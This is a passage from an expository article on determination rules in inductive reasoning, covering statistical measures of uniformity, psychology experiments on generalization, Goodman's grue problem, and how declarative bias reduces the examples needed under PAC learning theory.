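The word "some" matters in this definition because an outcome can have more than one determinant. The capital city of the state where a person lives also determines the state. In a set that contains both the capital and the zip code, neither is necessary, since each is enough by itself. The zip code is still relevant because it is necessary in the set that contains only the zip code. The shirt is not relevant to the number of steps, because any set that determines that number still does so without the shirt.

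A variable can be logically relevant and still have a statistical relevance of zero. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns the light on or off. The positions of the two switches together determine whether the light is on, but neither position does alone, so each switch is logically relevant. Suppose also that each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. If one switch is in the same position on two occasions, the probability that the light is in the same state on both is one half, the same as for any two occasions. Each switch therefore has a statistical relevance of zero. A program that tested one variable at a time and discarded every variable with an R of zero would discard both switches. It would have to test them as a pair to find that together they determine the light's state.

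### Comparison with R² and lambda

Statisticians already had measures of how well one variable predicts another, but Davies explains why none was quite what he wanted. The best known is R², the coefficient of determination. In regression, a statistician fits an equation that predicts an outcome from other variables, and R² is the share of the outcome's variance (its spread around the average) that the equation accounts for. If R² is 1, the predictors determine the outcome.

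If R² is less than 1, either the predictors leave out something that matters or the equation has the wrong form, and it is hard to know which. For example, if x takes the whole numbers from −2 to 2 and y is x², the best straight line for predicting y from x has an R² of 0, while a parabola has an R² of 1. R² therefore measures how well a particular model predicts the outcome, which is not always how well the variables could predict it.

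Uniformity requires no equation, because it only measures how often two cases match. But it works only for categories, such as species or languages, and Davies proposes his measures only for categorical data. If a researcher measures height to a tenth of a millimetre, almost no two people match. She can sort the heights into ranges, but the uniformity then depends on how wide she makes them.

For categories, statisticians use measures of association. Davies rules out the symmetric ones, because determination isn't symmetric. Others measure how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The one he names is **lambda**, from the statisticians Leo Goodman (no relation to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's work on induction) and William Kruskal. It compares how often someone would guess G wrongly with and without knowing F:

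λ = (errors without F − errors with F) / (errors without F)

In the handedness example, the best guess is always "right-handed", which is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the guesser knows the person's nationality. Lambda is therefore 0, although the uniformity is 0.82. Lambda measures an improvement on what people knew before, and Davies points out that this makes it more like relevance than like uniformity.

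Lambda and R are still not the same. Suppose there are two villages of equal size, and that every household in one of them owns a car but only 60% of households in the other do. The four measures give four different results for how well the village predicts car ownership:

| Measure | Value | What the value means here |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | 0.76 | Two households in the same village match 76% of the time, averaged over the villages |
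| Relevance | 0.08 | Any two households match 68% of the time, which is 8 points less |
| Lambda | 0 | The best guess is "owns a car" in both villages, so knowing the village prevents no errors |
| R² | 0.25 | The village accounts for a quarter of the variance in ownership |

A reasoner needs the uniformity to judge whether the next household in a village is likely to match one she has already seen. If she is deciding whether it's worth finding out which village a household is in, she needs one of the other three, depending on how she plans to use the answer. Knowing the village doesn't help if she only has to guess "car" or "no car", but it helps a lot if she has to estimate how many parking spaces each village needs.

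### How far people generalize from a few cases

Philosophers noticed long ago that people treat some things as uniform and others as variable. David Hume remarked that eggs look as alike as anything could, but nobody expects them all to taste the same. Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general truth, while in other cases a vast number of instances without an exception hardly helps. Thagard and Nisbett (1982), in *Variability and confirmation*, related the difference to how much people believe a kind of thing varies in a given kind of property. They also mentioned measuring this variability with a conditional probability, but Davies developed the idea.

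*The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) tested whether people reason in this way. 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had never taken a statistics course, were asked to imagine exploring a little-known island in the Pacific. They read about a blue bird called a shreeble that nests in a eucalyptus tree, an obese man with brown skin from a tribe called the Barratos, and a rare element called floridium that burns with a green flame and conducts electricity. They then estimated what percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos or samples of floridium had each property, and gave their reasons. Some students read about one example of each kind, others about three and others about 20. All examples of the same kind had the same properties.

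For both properties of floridium and for the skin colour of the Barratos, the most common estimate was 100%, even among students who had read about only one example. The students were more cautious about the other three properties, even after 20 examples. Their estimates after one example of the first three properties were significantly higher than their estimates after 20 examples of the other three (p < 0.01). The averages in the table below cover all three sample sizes and combine the results that Nisbett and colleagues report for students who gave different kinds of reasons.

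| Property | Average estimate | Students who gave uniformity as a reason | Students who gave variability as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 94% | 31 | 8 |
| Floridium burns green | 94% | 31 | 6 |
| Barratos are brown | 94% | 31 | 8 |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 84% | 8 | 19 |
| Shreebles are blue | 81% | 6 | 22 |
| Barratos are obese | 58% | 5 | 31 |

The same man was both brown and obese, so neither the number of examples nor their similarity to the rest of the tribe can explain why the students generalized so much more readily from his skin colour than from his weight. The students' reasons also fit their estimates, since the five who expected the Barratos to be alike in weight estimated on average that 79% were obese, while the 31 who expected variation estimated 53%.

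Nisbett and colleagues also expected larger samples to matter mainly where people believe that a group is variable. The evidence for this was mixed. Students who had read about more obese tribesmen gave higher estimates of obesity (p < 0.001), but the effect of sample size on the estimates for blue shreebles was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

For floridium, the students seem to have relied on something close to a decision rule. As Nisbett and colleagues put it, people expect that either all samples of an element conduct electricity or none do. For the birds, the students expected something more like a uniformity of about 0.8. The percentage of shreebles that someone expects to be blue after seeing one blue shreeble is also the chance that the next one will match it.

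However, the students gave their reasons after their estimates, so some may have made up a reason to fit a number they had already chosen. Another experiment in the same paper partly addresses this problem by changing people's beliefs about variability before they made their estimates. 115 Michigan students watched videotapes of male students making choices, such as whether to wait alone or with other people, then estimated how many of 100 participants had made each choice. Some believed that the men on the tapes went to Michigan, and others that they went to Ohio State. Half of the viewers had first listed the most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question, which was meant to remind them how alike its students were. These viewers generalized more from the men they saw (p < 0.05).

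That experiment was also a partial replication of one by George Quattrone and Edward Jones, who had found that Princeton and Rutgers students generalized more readily about the other university than about their own. They attributed this to people's greater familiarity with the variety in their own group. The Michigan students who had made no lists showed a difference of similar size, but it was only marginally significant.

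In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) showed how a learner could acquire such expectations from experience. Nelson Goodman used "overhypothesis" for a more general hypothesis, such as "each tribe is uniform in skin colour", that supports a narrower one. The researchers gave a statistical model made-up data on 20 members of each of 20 tribes. Each tribe had a single skin colour, brown in half the tribes and white in the others, and between 10% and 40% of each tribe was obese. They then gave the model one brown, obese member of a new tribe. It predicted that about 99% of the new tribe was brown, but it needed many more obese members before it predicted that most of the tribe was obese. A version that could not learn how much tribes vary predicted 75% for both properties.

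The simulation shows that a learner who starts with no opinion about which properties are uniform can work this out from earlier groups and then generalize from a single case. It doesn't show that the Michigan students had learned this way, since Kemp and colleagues chose the data to fit the beliefs the students had reported.

Children seem to need time to learn this. Brandone (2016), in *Changes in Beliefs About Category Homogeneity and Variability Across Childhood*, asked 207 children aged 4 to 11 and 49 adults to predict how common a property would be among members of an unfamiliar category. Children under six tended to expect that every member would have it. Older children paid more attention to the kind of property.

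## How a determination rule can be known before the new case is seen

A reasoner needs grounds for a determination rule before she looks at the new case. The source case cannot provide them, because a single Italian is as consistent with "nationality determines first name" as with "nationality determines native language".

### Four routes to a rule

Davies and Russell end their 1987 paper with four ways to acquire a determination rule. They do little more than name them, but examples are easy to supply:

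1. Deduce the rule from other facts. If a zip code determines a state and a state determines a governor, then by transitivity a zip code determines a governor.
2. Induce it from instances. A researcher can compare pairs of people of the same nationality and count how many pairs share a native language. Programs can also search databases for such patterns.
3. Induce it from specific rules. Someone who believes that all Italians speak Italian, all Danes speak Danish and all Hungarians speak Hungarian may conclude that nationality determines language.
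4. Generalize from narrower determination rules. Someone who knows that all cars in Kenya keep to the same side of the road, and that all cars in France do too, may conclude that the country determines the side. She doesn't have to know which side it is in either country.

Davies and Russell call the inductive routes to a determination rule "conceptually straightforward, if pragmatically troublesome". They are straightforward because the definition of determination makes clear what to count. But a count that includes the wrong cases can mislead, and Russell had already proposed a condition to prevent this.

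### The external evidence requirement

Suppose a traveller wants to know whether all Italians speak Italian, which Russell calls the base-level rule. A higher-level rule, such as "nationality determines language", can support the base-level rule if the higher-level rule and her observations of Italians would together imply it. Russell also requires the higher-level rule to have instances, preferably many, that are not instances of the base-level rule. He calls this the external evidence requirement. Danes who speak Danish provide such evidence, because they support the rule about nationality and are not Italians.

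Without this requirement, any generalization could supply its own support. After meeting Giuseppe, the traveller could propose that either all Italians are called Giuseppe or none are. Nothing she has seen contradicts this, and together with Giuseppe's case it implies that all of them are. But Giuseppe is also her only evidence for the proposal, so she would be counting him twice. If she considers other nationalities instead, she will soon remember two Danes with different first names. Russell thinks she rejects the conclusion about Giuseppe because she knows that almost all social groups use a variety of names.

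The decision rule that all cars in Japan keep to the same side of the road is a harder case. Most people believe it without having been to Japan, but its only possible instances are cars in Japan. If those cars drive on the left, they are also instances of the base-level rule that all cars in Japan drive on the left, so the decision rule fails the requirement. According to Russell, people believe it because of a more general rule, that the country determines the side of the road, which has instances in Kenya, France and everywhere else. Similarly, a driver who has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge can believe the decision rule about its tolls because of other bridges.

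To find out what forms a higher-level rule can take, Russell wrote a program that started from "all P are Q" and worked backwards through the sets of facts that would imply it. There were 20 possibilities one step back, each with about 350 predecessors on average, so he told the program which paths looked promising. He concluded that three forms capture most of the relevant information: ordinary implications, determination rules, and a weaker kind of determination rule that needs several cases. Because the search relied on his judgment of which paths were plausible, it does not rule out other useful forms.

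### Grue and overhypotheses

External evidence is not enough if the reasoner describes it in the wrong terms. Nelson Goodman showed this with the invented word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines using a future time t. A thing is grue if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. If t is next New Year's Day, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first generalization implies that emeralds first examined on or after that day will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

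A ban on words whose definitions mention a time would rule out different words in different languages. Goodman made this point by defining "bleen" in the same way as "grue", but with the colours swapped. In a language that has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, the definition of "green" mentions a time, because a green thing is one that is grue if examined before t and bleen if not. Russell adds an imaginary species of weevil that lives only on treasury bonds with a fixed maturity date. Properties like grue would seem natural to these weevils.

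Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in far more predictions than "grue", so he preferred "green" when both fit the evidence equally well. Entrenchment describes how people choose their words, and Goodman did not think anyone could give a deeper justification.

Goodman also held that an overhypothesis can support a generalization. Kemp and colleagues retell his example of a stack of bags filled with marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She forms the overhypothesis that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. When she then draws one black marble from a new bag, she concludes that the rest of that bag is black too.

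Goodman's idea of an overhypothesis is close to a determination rule, and Russell argues that the two differ mostly in notation. Goodman worked with properties of single things, such as being an emerald and being green. To state the overhypothesis that every type of jewel is uniform in colour, he needed further properties that apply to whole classes. Russell instead writes "x is an emerald" as "x is a jewel of type emerald", which makes the type a variable. The overhypothesis then means that any two jewels of the same type have the same colour. In his words, "an overhypothesis is essentially a determination". Goodman was describing the evidence that people do take into account, though, while Russell wanted to identify all the evidence that they should.

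However, determination rules do not solve the grue problem. Suppose somebody sorts jewels into grue, bleen, red and so on. The evidence so far supports the rule that jewel type determines this classification just as well as the rule that it determines colour. Yet from one green emerald, the two rules lead to conflicting predictions about next year.

Russell's reply is to look at how similar predictions have turned out. In 1971 every known emerald fitted the property "green until 1972 and blue thereafter", but a year later the prediction that emeralds would be blue had failed. This is a good reason to distrust such properties, but a sceptic can use the same construction again and say that predictions of this kind fail until New Year and succeed thereafter, which also fits everything observed so far. To answer this, Russell would have to appeal to a still more general regularity, such as that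 a whole class of things does not change its intrinsic properties on a particular date.

### Extended determinations

People often find one case unconvincing but are satisfied after several that agree. One explanation is that they have only weak evidence for the determination rule and want to be reassured. Another is that they are using a weaker rule, which Russell calls an extended determination:

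∀w, z, y₁, …, yₙ ((P(y₁, w) ∧ Q(y₁, z) ∧ … ∧ P(yₙ, w) ∧ Q(yₙ, z)) ⇒ ∀x (P(x, w) ⇒ Q(x, z)))

Let P(x, w) mean that jewel x is of type w, let Q(x, z) mean that it has colour z, and let y₁ to yₙ be n different jewels. The formula then means that if n jewels of the same type all have the same colour, every jewel of that type has that colour. When n is 1, this is an ordinary determination rule.

Diamonds can be black, yellow, blue, pink or white, so jewel type does not determine colour, and that rule cannot justify inferring from one green emerald that all emeralds are green. The extended rule, that if n jewels of one type are all the same colour then every jewel of that type is that colour, may still be true. Russell supports it with sapphires, rubies and amethysts, which he takes to be uniformly blue, red and purple. None of these is an emerald, so they count as external evidence. Diamonds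 don't count against the extended rule, because n diamonds are unlikely to all be the same colour, and if they differ, the rule implies nothing about the rest.

How large n must be depends on how varied the mixed types are. If the five colours of diamond were equally common, five random diamonds would all match only once in 625 times. But if 90% of diamonds were white, five would match 59% of the time and 20 would still match 12% of the time. Sapphires, one of Russell's supporting examples, may be a counterexample, because jewellers sell pink and yellow ones as well as the familiar blue. A customer who had seen 20 blue sapphires could wrongly conclude that all sapphires are blue. Russell writes that n "really just means 'many'", which leaves open how many are enough.

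### How many groups are enough

The same question arises for the groups. If three nations have each been found to have a single native language, how confident can a traveller be that a fourth does too?

Suppose that she has sampled k groups independently and at random, and that every one was uniform. If π is the share of all groups that are not uniform, the chance of such a run is (1 − π)^k. She can set this chance at 5% and solve for π:

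(1 − π)^k = 0.05

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

This is the 95% upper bound on the share of groups that are not uniform. If the true share were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such samples would contain only uniform groups.

| Groups sampled, all of them uniform | 95% upper bound on the share that are not |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. In its example, the cancer drug cisplatin can cause hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and a treatment is meant to protect them. If seven patients receive the treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the true rate is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding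 from so few patients that a treatment is harmless. The same caution applies to a determination rule that has held in seven groups.

After ten uniform groups, the upper bound on the share of groups that are not uniform is 26%, but the share could be zero. If the traveller started out thinking that every possible share was equally likely, her best estimate of the chance that the next group is not uniform should now be one in 12. If one of the ten groups had not been uniform, the upper bound would have been 39%.

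Studying more members of the same groups does not increase k. A traveller who has met 500 Italians and 500 Danes knows a lot about Italy and Denmark, but she has sampled only two nations, and the upper bound for two is 78%. Kemp and colleagues found the same pattern in their statistical model. They gave it 64 marbles from bags that were each uniform in colour, and varied the number of bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the model assigned a fairly high probability to those bags being uniform, but not to bags in general being uniform. The probability for bags in general was highest with two marbles from each of 32 bags. One marble from each of 64 bags provided no evidence about uniformity, because it takes at least two marbles to see whether a bag contains a mixture.

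Two marbles from a mixed bag can match by luck. By the formula, 32 matching pairs put an upper bound of 9% on the chance that a pair from a random bag fails to match. But if every mixed bag were half black and half white, half the pairs from mixed bags would match, so up to 18% of the bags could be mixed. If the mixed bags contained only a few odd marbles, the share of mixed bags could be much higher.

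### Why hand-picked groups are not a sample

The calculation assumes that the groups are independent random draws from a population that also includes the new group. Davies makes a similar assumption when he proposes to estimate uniformity from a sample. People who support a determination rule with a few examples rarely meet this condition.

Someone who wants to show that nationality determines language will probably think of countries such as Italy, Denmark and Hungary, whose languages share their names. She could list ten of these even if half the world's countries were multilingual, so her list is almost no evidence of how common multilingual countries are. Her examples may also not be independent. Chile, Argentina and Uruguay are mostly Spanish-speaking because they were all once Spanish colonies, so together they provide less evidence than three countries with separate histories. Even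 a random sample of European countries would not show her whether the rule holds in places like Papua New Guinea, whose people speak more than 800 languages.

Young children seem to learn such rules from very small samples. Kemp and colleagues describe an experiment in which Linda Smith and her colleagues taught 17-month-olds the names of four new kinds of object. The children saw two objects of each kind, which had the same shape but differed in colour, texture and size. After eight weeks, the experimenters showed them an object of a fifth kind and asked them to pick another of the same kind from three objects, only one of which had the same shape. They chose the object with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a replication, although children do not normally choose by shape in this way even at 19 months.

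With four groups, the upper bound is 53%, so the children generalized further than the formula supports. The sample was also not random, because the experimenters chose kinds that were uniform in shape. The rule worked for the children because everyday objects with the same name usually have similar shapes. During the training they also learned more names for objects in daily life.

### Rules derived from mechanisms

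A reasoner who knows why a rule holds doesn't have to rely on the number of groups alone. For example, children learn the language spoken around them. A reasoner who knows this can tell, without having sampled similar countries, that nationality will determine native language in a country where everyone speaks the same language at home, but not in a country like Papua New Guinea, where neighbouring villages may speak different languages. She can also tell that village is the determinant to use there instead, since a villager's neighbours probably share his native language even if most of his compatriots don't.

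Traffic works in a similar way. Drivers who meet head-on will crash unless they keep to the same side, so any place with two-way roads needs a common rule, including a country founded tomorrow. This reasoning also suggests that places need the same rule because they share roads, rather than because they share a government. Cars drive on the left in the US Virgin Islands and on the right in the rest of the United States, but this causes no collisions because no road connects the islands to the mainland. Someone who had only observed that countries tend to keep to one side would not have known where to expect this exception.

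Some mechanisms support a rule without any sampling of groups. One of the determination rules Davies and Russell list is that a program's input determines its output. A programmer can deduce this from how a computer carries out instructions, even for a program that nobody has run. She does have to check that the program doesn't use the time of day, a random number or anything else she has left out of the input.

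The main limit on such rules is that they extend to new kinds of case only if the mechanism is present there and nothing else interferes with it. For example, a child whose parents speak Danish may grow up speaking another language if they send her to live with relatives abroad. A reasoner who can't inspect the mechanism in the new case has to assume that it is present, and she needs separate evidence for that assumption.

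Knowing enough about a mechanism can make the source unnecessary. Emeralds are a variety of the mineral beryl. In Russell's example, someone who knows that everything made of a certain type of beryl is green can conclude that emeralds are green without looking at one. The source is still needed when knowledge of the mechanism is partial. A chemist may know that a stone's composition and crystal structure determine its colour but be unable to calculate the colour, so she has to look at one such stone to find out. Her knowledge also explains why diamonds vary in colour, since traces of nitrogen can make a diamond yellow and traces of boron can make it blue. "Type of jewel" is therefore too coarse a category to determine a diamond's colour.

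### The regress

Each of these justifications can itself be questioned. The traveller trusts the rule about Italians because of a rule about nations, and she trusts that rule because of the nations she knows. She still needs a reason to think other nations are like them. She can appeal to a more general rule or to a mechanism, but someone had to learn about the mechanism from observations too. If every induction needs support from a more general one, the series of justifications never ends.

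Russell accepts that justification has to end somewhere, and that at that point the reasoner must expect a pattern to continue simply because it has held so far. He sees higher-level rules as a way to postpone this point, and he mentions a suggestion by the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian that humans may be able to postpone it so far that the first inductions took place through evolution. This could explain where people's earliest expectations come from, but it doesn't show that they are correct, since expectations that helped their ancestors survive could fail in new conditions.

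Goodman was less troubled by the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took David Hume to have shown that no general justification of induction is possible, and he thought the same was true of deduction. Logicians accept rules that agree with the particular inferences they find convincing, and they give up inferences that conflict with rules they are unwilling to change. Goodman thought nobody could ask more of induction. Others doubt that any universal principle underlies all induction, and Norton holds that local facts license every induction.

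Moving the induction to a higher level brings in more evidence, even if some induction remains unjustified. One Italian on his own is very little evidence about other Italians. With the rule about nations, the traveller can also use what she knows about Danes, Hungarians and people of other nations.

"Nationality determines language" covers every nation, so it is more likely to be false than the claim that Italians all share a language. If she believes the general rule without exceptions and is wrong, she could draw false conclusions about many countries. She can avoid this by relying only on the narrower claim about Italy. Her evidence from other nations may make that claim very probable, even though it would be rash to conclude that every nation is uniform.

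The model that Kemp and colleagues built learns how uniform bags tend to be, but it still needs a starting assumption about uniformity, which the researchers had to specify before it saw any marbles. They gave it a weak expectation that bags would be uniform, and report that changing the strength of this expectation made little difference to the general pattern of its predictions. Ideally, they write, they would add further levels until the assumption at the top is simple enough to be innate. In their simulation of the island tribes, the model had 20 earlier tribes to learn from. A learner who has seen only two or three groups has much less evidence to correct a bad starting assumption, so her conclusions depend more on it.

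## Determination rules in machine learning

A program that learns from examples also has to start from an assumption. If it has seen the nationality and native language of 50 people, the data are still consistent with the 51st having any native language. To make a prediction, the program needs a basis for choosing among generalizations that all fit the examples. Machine learning researchers call this basis **bias**, without implying prejudice.

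In the 1980s, the bias was usually a restriction on the form of the rules that a program could consider. Some programs considered only rules that join their conditions with "and". Such a restriction is easy to program, but it is often hard to see what belief about the world would justify it. Russell and Grosof (1987), in *A Declarative Approach to Bias in Concept Learning*, proposed writing the bias as a sentence of logic instead, which is called **declarative bias**. A determination rule is one example.

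### How a rule limits the hypothesis space

The hypothesis space is the set of functions that a learning program has not ruled out. Suppose a program is given the rule that whether it is Sunday determines whether a certain shop is open. Only four functions fit this rule: the shop is always open, never open, open only on Sundays, or open every day except Sunday. The rule is therefore equivalent to these four possibilities joined by "or".

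If the program then learns that the shop was closed last Sunday, it can rule out "always open" and "open only on Sundays". If it also learns that the shop was open on Tuesday, it can rule out "never open". This leaves "open every day except Sunday", which follows deductively from the rule and the two examples. *Declarative Bias* (Russell and Grosof, 1990) shows that, in general, a program's commitment to a hypothesis space is equivalent to belief in a certain logical sentence.

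The sentence has the advantage that a program can derive it from its other knowledge. Russell and Grosof tried this with Meta-DENDRAL, an earlier program that learned how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer. Its programmers had given it a fixed vocabulary for describing molecules, and it could not learn rules about features outside it. Russell and Grosof expressed the choice of vocabulary as a set of determinations and derived it from basic knowledge of chemistry. In *A Sketch of Autonomous Learning using Declarative Bias* (1990), they make this the general plan for a learning program, which would first derive a bias suited to the question and then deduce the answer from the bias and the examples.

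If the bias is false, the correct function isn't in the hypothesis space. For example, if the shop is closed one Tuesday for a public holiday, none of the four functions fits the examples. *Shift of Bias As Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Grosof and Russell, 1990) treats the bias as a default, which the program weakens when an observation contradicts it. But without such an observation, the program can't detect that the bias is false. If its examples don't include a holiday, it will keep predicting that the shop is open on a Tuesday holiday.

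### What the example adds

In explanation-based learning, an example adds no information. Dietterich makes this precise in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*. By his definition, a program learns "at the knowledge level" only if there is a change in what it could work out with unlimited time.

One of Dietterich's cases is a program that decides whether it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with a theory that is complete but slow to use. Given one example of a safe pair, it proves that the pair is safe and extracts from the proof the rule that x can go on y if x's volume times its density is less than y's volume times its density. The rule makes the program much faster, but by Dietterich's definition the program has learned nothing at the knowledge level, because with unlimited time it could have given the same answers before it saw the example.

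By contrast, a program given only the rule that nationality determines native language can't work out what the British speak, however long it runs. Once it is also given one British person's native language, it can deduce the answer. So it learns at the knowledge level, although every step is a deduction. Dietterich points out that an ordinary database program also learns by this definition, since it can answer new questions after somebody types in a new fact.

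The two methods can work together. PED, a program Sridhar Mahadevan described in 1989, has an incomplete theory and uses determinations to mark the gaps. When it can prove from an example that John is American and speaks English, it adds the missing rule that all Americans speak English, then uses that rule like any other part of its theory.

### How many examples a rule saves

Suppose each case has ten yes-or-no features and the outcome is also yes or no. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible descriptions of a case, and a function can assign either outcome to each, so there are 2^1,024 possible functions. If the learner knows that three particular features determine the outcome, only the 2^3 = 8 combinations of their values matter, and the number of possible functions falls to 2^8 = 256.

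A theorem by B. K. Natarajan converts these figures into numbers of examples. It belongs to the theory of **probably approximately correct** (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The number of examples that is sufficient is:

m = (1/ε)(D ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

- m is the number of examples, which the learner receives at random.
- ε (epsilon) is the error that the learner is willing to accept, as a share of future cases. With ε = 0.1, the learned function may be wrong about one case in ten.
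- δ (delta) is the accepted risk that the examples are so unrepresentative that the error turns out larger than ε.
- D is the dimension of the hypothesis space, which is the number of functions in it expressed as a power of two. For 256 functions, D is 8.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

A function that is wrong about more than a share ε of cases has a chance of less than 1 − ε of agreeing with one random example, and less than (1 − ε)^m of agreeing with all m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since the space contains 2^D functions, the chance that at least one such function agrees with all m examples is at most 2^D × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

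With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner without a determination rule needs 10 × (1,024 × 0.693 + 3.0), or about 7,130 examples. The learner who knows the three features needs 10 × (8 × 0.693 + 3.0), or about 86.

The formula's figure for the first learner, 7,130 examples, exceeds the 1,024 possible descriptions because random examples repeat and the figure has to be enough however common or rare each description is. If all descriptions are equally common and the learner guesses whenever a description is new, about 1,650 examples bring the expected error down to 10%, while the learner who knows the three features needs only 13. The reduction is then more than a hundredfold, compared with about 83-fold by the formula.

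The guarantee requires that the determination rule be true and that future cases come from the same source as the examples, with the same frequencies. If some combinations of the three features never occurred among the examples but become common later, the learned function can be wrong about all of them.

### People with several nationalities

The rule about nationality and language becomes ambiguous when some people have two nationalities or speak two languages. Russell's thesis gives five ways to make it precise. Mahadevan and Tadepalli (1994) calculated how much each version helps a learner in *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*, and found that small changes in wording make an enormous difference.

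In the strictest version, any two people who share a nationality speak exactly the same languages. Mahadevan and Tadepalli imagine that John and Lisa are American, Isabella is Italian and Giuseppe is both. Giuseppe must then speak the same languages as John and Lisa, and the same as Isabella, so all four speak the same languages even though Isabella and John have no nationality in common. One dual national merges two countries into what Mahadevan and Tadepalli call a "continent". This makes learning easy, because the learner needs only one set of languages for each continent and there can't be more continents than countries. But the rule is plainly false in a world with dual nationals.

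The obvious fix is to require people to speak the same languages only if they have exactly the same nationalities. Giuseppe then belongs to a separate group of Italian Americans, so we can't infer his languages from John's or Isabella's. But the number of groups can grow exponentially, because ten nationalities can form 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.

A more natural assumption is that each nationality has its own set of languages and a person speaks the languages of all their nationalities. If the learner first meets Giuseppe, who is both American and Italian and speaks English and Italian, it provisionally assigns both languages to both countries. When it meets John, who is only American and speaks only English, it removes Italian from the American set. It likewise removes English from the Italian set when it meets Isabella, who is only Italian and speaks only Italian. This version needs no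 more examples than the strictest one, and dual nationals no longer cause the learner to treat two countries as one.

Russell also gave a version in simpler logic that approximates this idea. It says that if one person has all of another's nationalities, he also speaks all of the other's languages. In the weakest version, two people who share a nationality have at least one language in common.

The next table applies Mahadevan and Tadepalli's results to an invented population with ten nationalities and five languages. Each person is described by 20 yes-or-no features, which can distinguish about a million people. As before, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05.

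| What the learner knows | D | Number of examples that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5.2 million | 36 million |
| People who share a nationality speak exactly the same languages | At most 50 | 377 |
| A person speaks the languages of all her nationalities | 50 | 377 |
| People with exactly the same nationalities speak the same languages | 5,120 | 35,500 |
| If A's nationalities include all of B's, so do A's languages | 160 to 5,120 | At most 35,500 |
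| People who share a nationality share at least one language | 4.2 to 5.2 million | 29 to 36 million |

The weakest rule hardly helps. Even if everybody has the same nationality and speaks English, each person may or may not speak each of the other four languages, so the learner has to find this out person by person.

Mahadevan and Tadepalli call a hypothesis space learnable if the number of examples needed grows only as a polynomial, such as n², in the length n of a description. Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of people a description can distinguish, so a learner who had to meet a fixed share of them would soon need too many examples. By this standard, the two rules with a D of about 50 are learnable as long as the number of nationalities is polynomial in n. The two rules about combinations of nationalities are learnable only if the number of nationalities grows no faster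 than the logarithm of n. The rule that people share at least one language isn't learnable at all.

The negative results assume the worst case. Mahadevan and Tadepalli also consider what would happen if everybody could have only a small, fixed number of nationalities. The rule about people with exactly the same nationalities looked unworkable mainly because it allowed for people with many nationalities. If nobody has more than two of the ten, only 55 combinations are possible, D falls from 5,120 to 275, and about 1,940 examples are enough.

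### What exceptions cost

Mahadevan and Tadepalli treat a rule with exceptions as a true rule plus a list of corrections. Each correction takes n bits to identify a person and one bit per language to record which languages that person speaks. In the invented population, that is 20 + 5 = 25 bits, so each exception the rule allows adds about 25 to D and about 173 to the number of examples that is sufficient. Allowing ten exceptions anywhere in the population raises that number from 377 to about 2,130.

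The same method covers Russell's extended determinations, under which the learner waits for several agreeing cases before generalizing. If three Spanish-speaking Americans are enough to show that every American speaks Spanish, then one or two Americans can speak it as exceptions, but not three. This limits the exceptions to two for each combination of nationality and language, and the rule remains learnable.

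For partial determinations, which hold with a certain probability, the condition is strict because the number of exceptions has to be polynomial in n, while the population grows as 2^n. If the formula allows n² exceptions, a population of a million may contain 400, so the rule has to hold about 99.96% of the time. With descriptions twice as long, it may fail only about once in 700 million cases. Real exceptions don't become rarer in this way. A country with a French-speaking minority of 5% is likely to keep a minority of about 5% as it grows.

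The condition is so strict because PAC learning has to work for every distribution of examples, including one in which the exceptional people turn up most often. A learner who expects to meet people in proportion to their numbers needs only a weaker condition. If 5% of each nation are exceptions and she accepts an error of 10%, she can learn each nation's majority language and ignore the exceptions.

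### Chains of rules

When many features are relevant, knowing which ones they are doesn't save many examples. With 16 relevant yes-or-no features, D is 2^16 = 65,536, and the learner may need about 454,000 examples.

But the learner may also know how the features work together. In a house with a siren, for example, whether a door is open and whether the system is armed determine whether there is a burglary signal. Smoke and heat determine whether there is a fire signal, and the two signals determine whether the siren sounds. These rules form a tree, with the siren at the root, the two signals in the middle and the four observable features at the leaves. Russell (1988) showed in *Tree-Structured Bias* how much such a tree reduces the hypothesis space.

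With only four inputs the gain is small. If 16 inputs are joined in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on up to the root, the tree has 15 junctions. Each junction can combine its two yes-or-no values in 16 ways, so there are at most 16^15 = 2^60 functions. D is therefore at most 60 instead of 65,536, and about 446 examples are enough. Each additional input adds one junction and at most 4 to D, so the number of examples grows linearly with the number of inputs.

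By transitivity, the tree also implies that all 16 inputs together determine the outcome. A learner who kept only that rule would again face all 65,536 input combinations, because the saving comes from the intermediate steps.

Even with enough examples, the learner may not be able to find the right function in a reasonable time. In the house, she sees the door, the smoke and the siren, but never the two signals. If she could see the signals, she could learn each junction separately from its four combinations of inputs. Instead, she has to find functions for all the junctions that together fit the examples, and changing one may require changing others. Mahadevan and Tadepalli report that a program able to do this efficiently for every tree, from random examples alone, could also learn arbitrary formulas of Boolean logic. Such a program could be used to break codes such as RSA, so most researchers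 believe that no efficient method exists.

### Learning by choosing the cases

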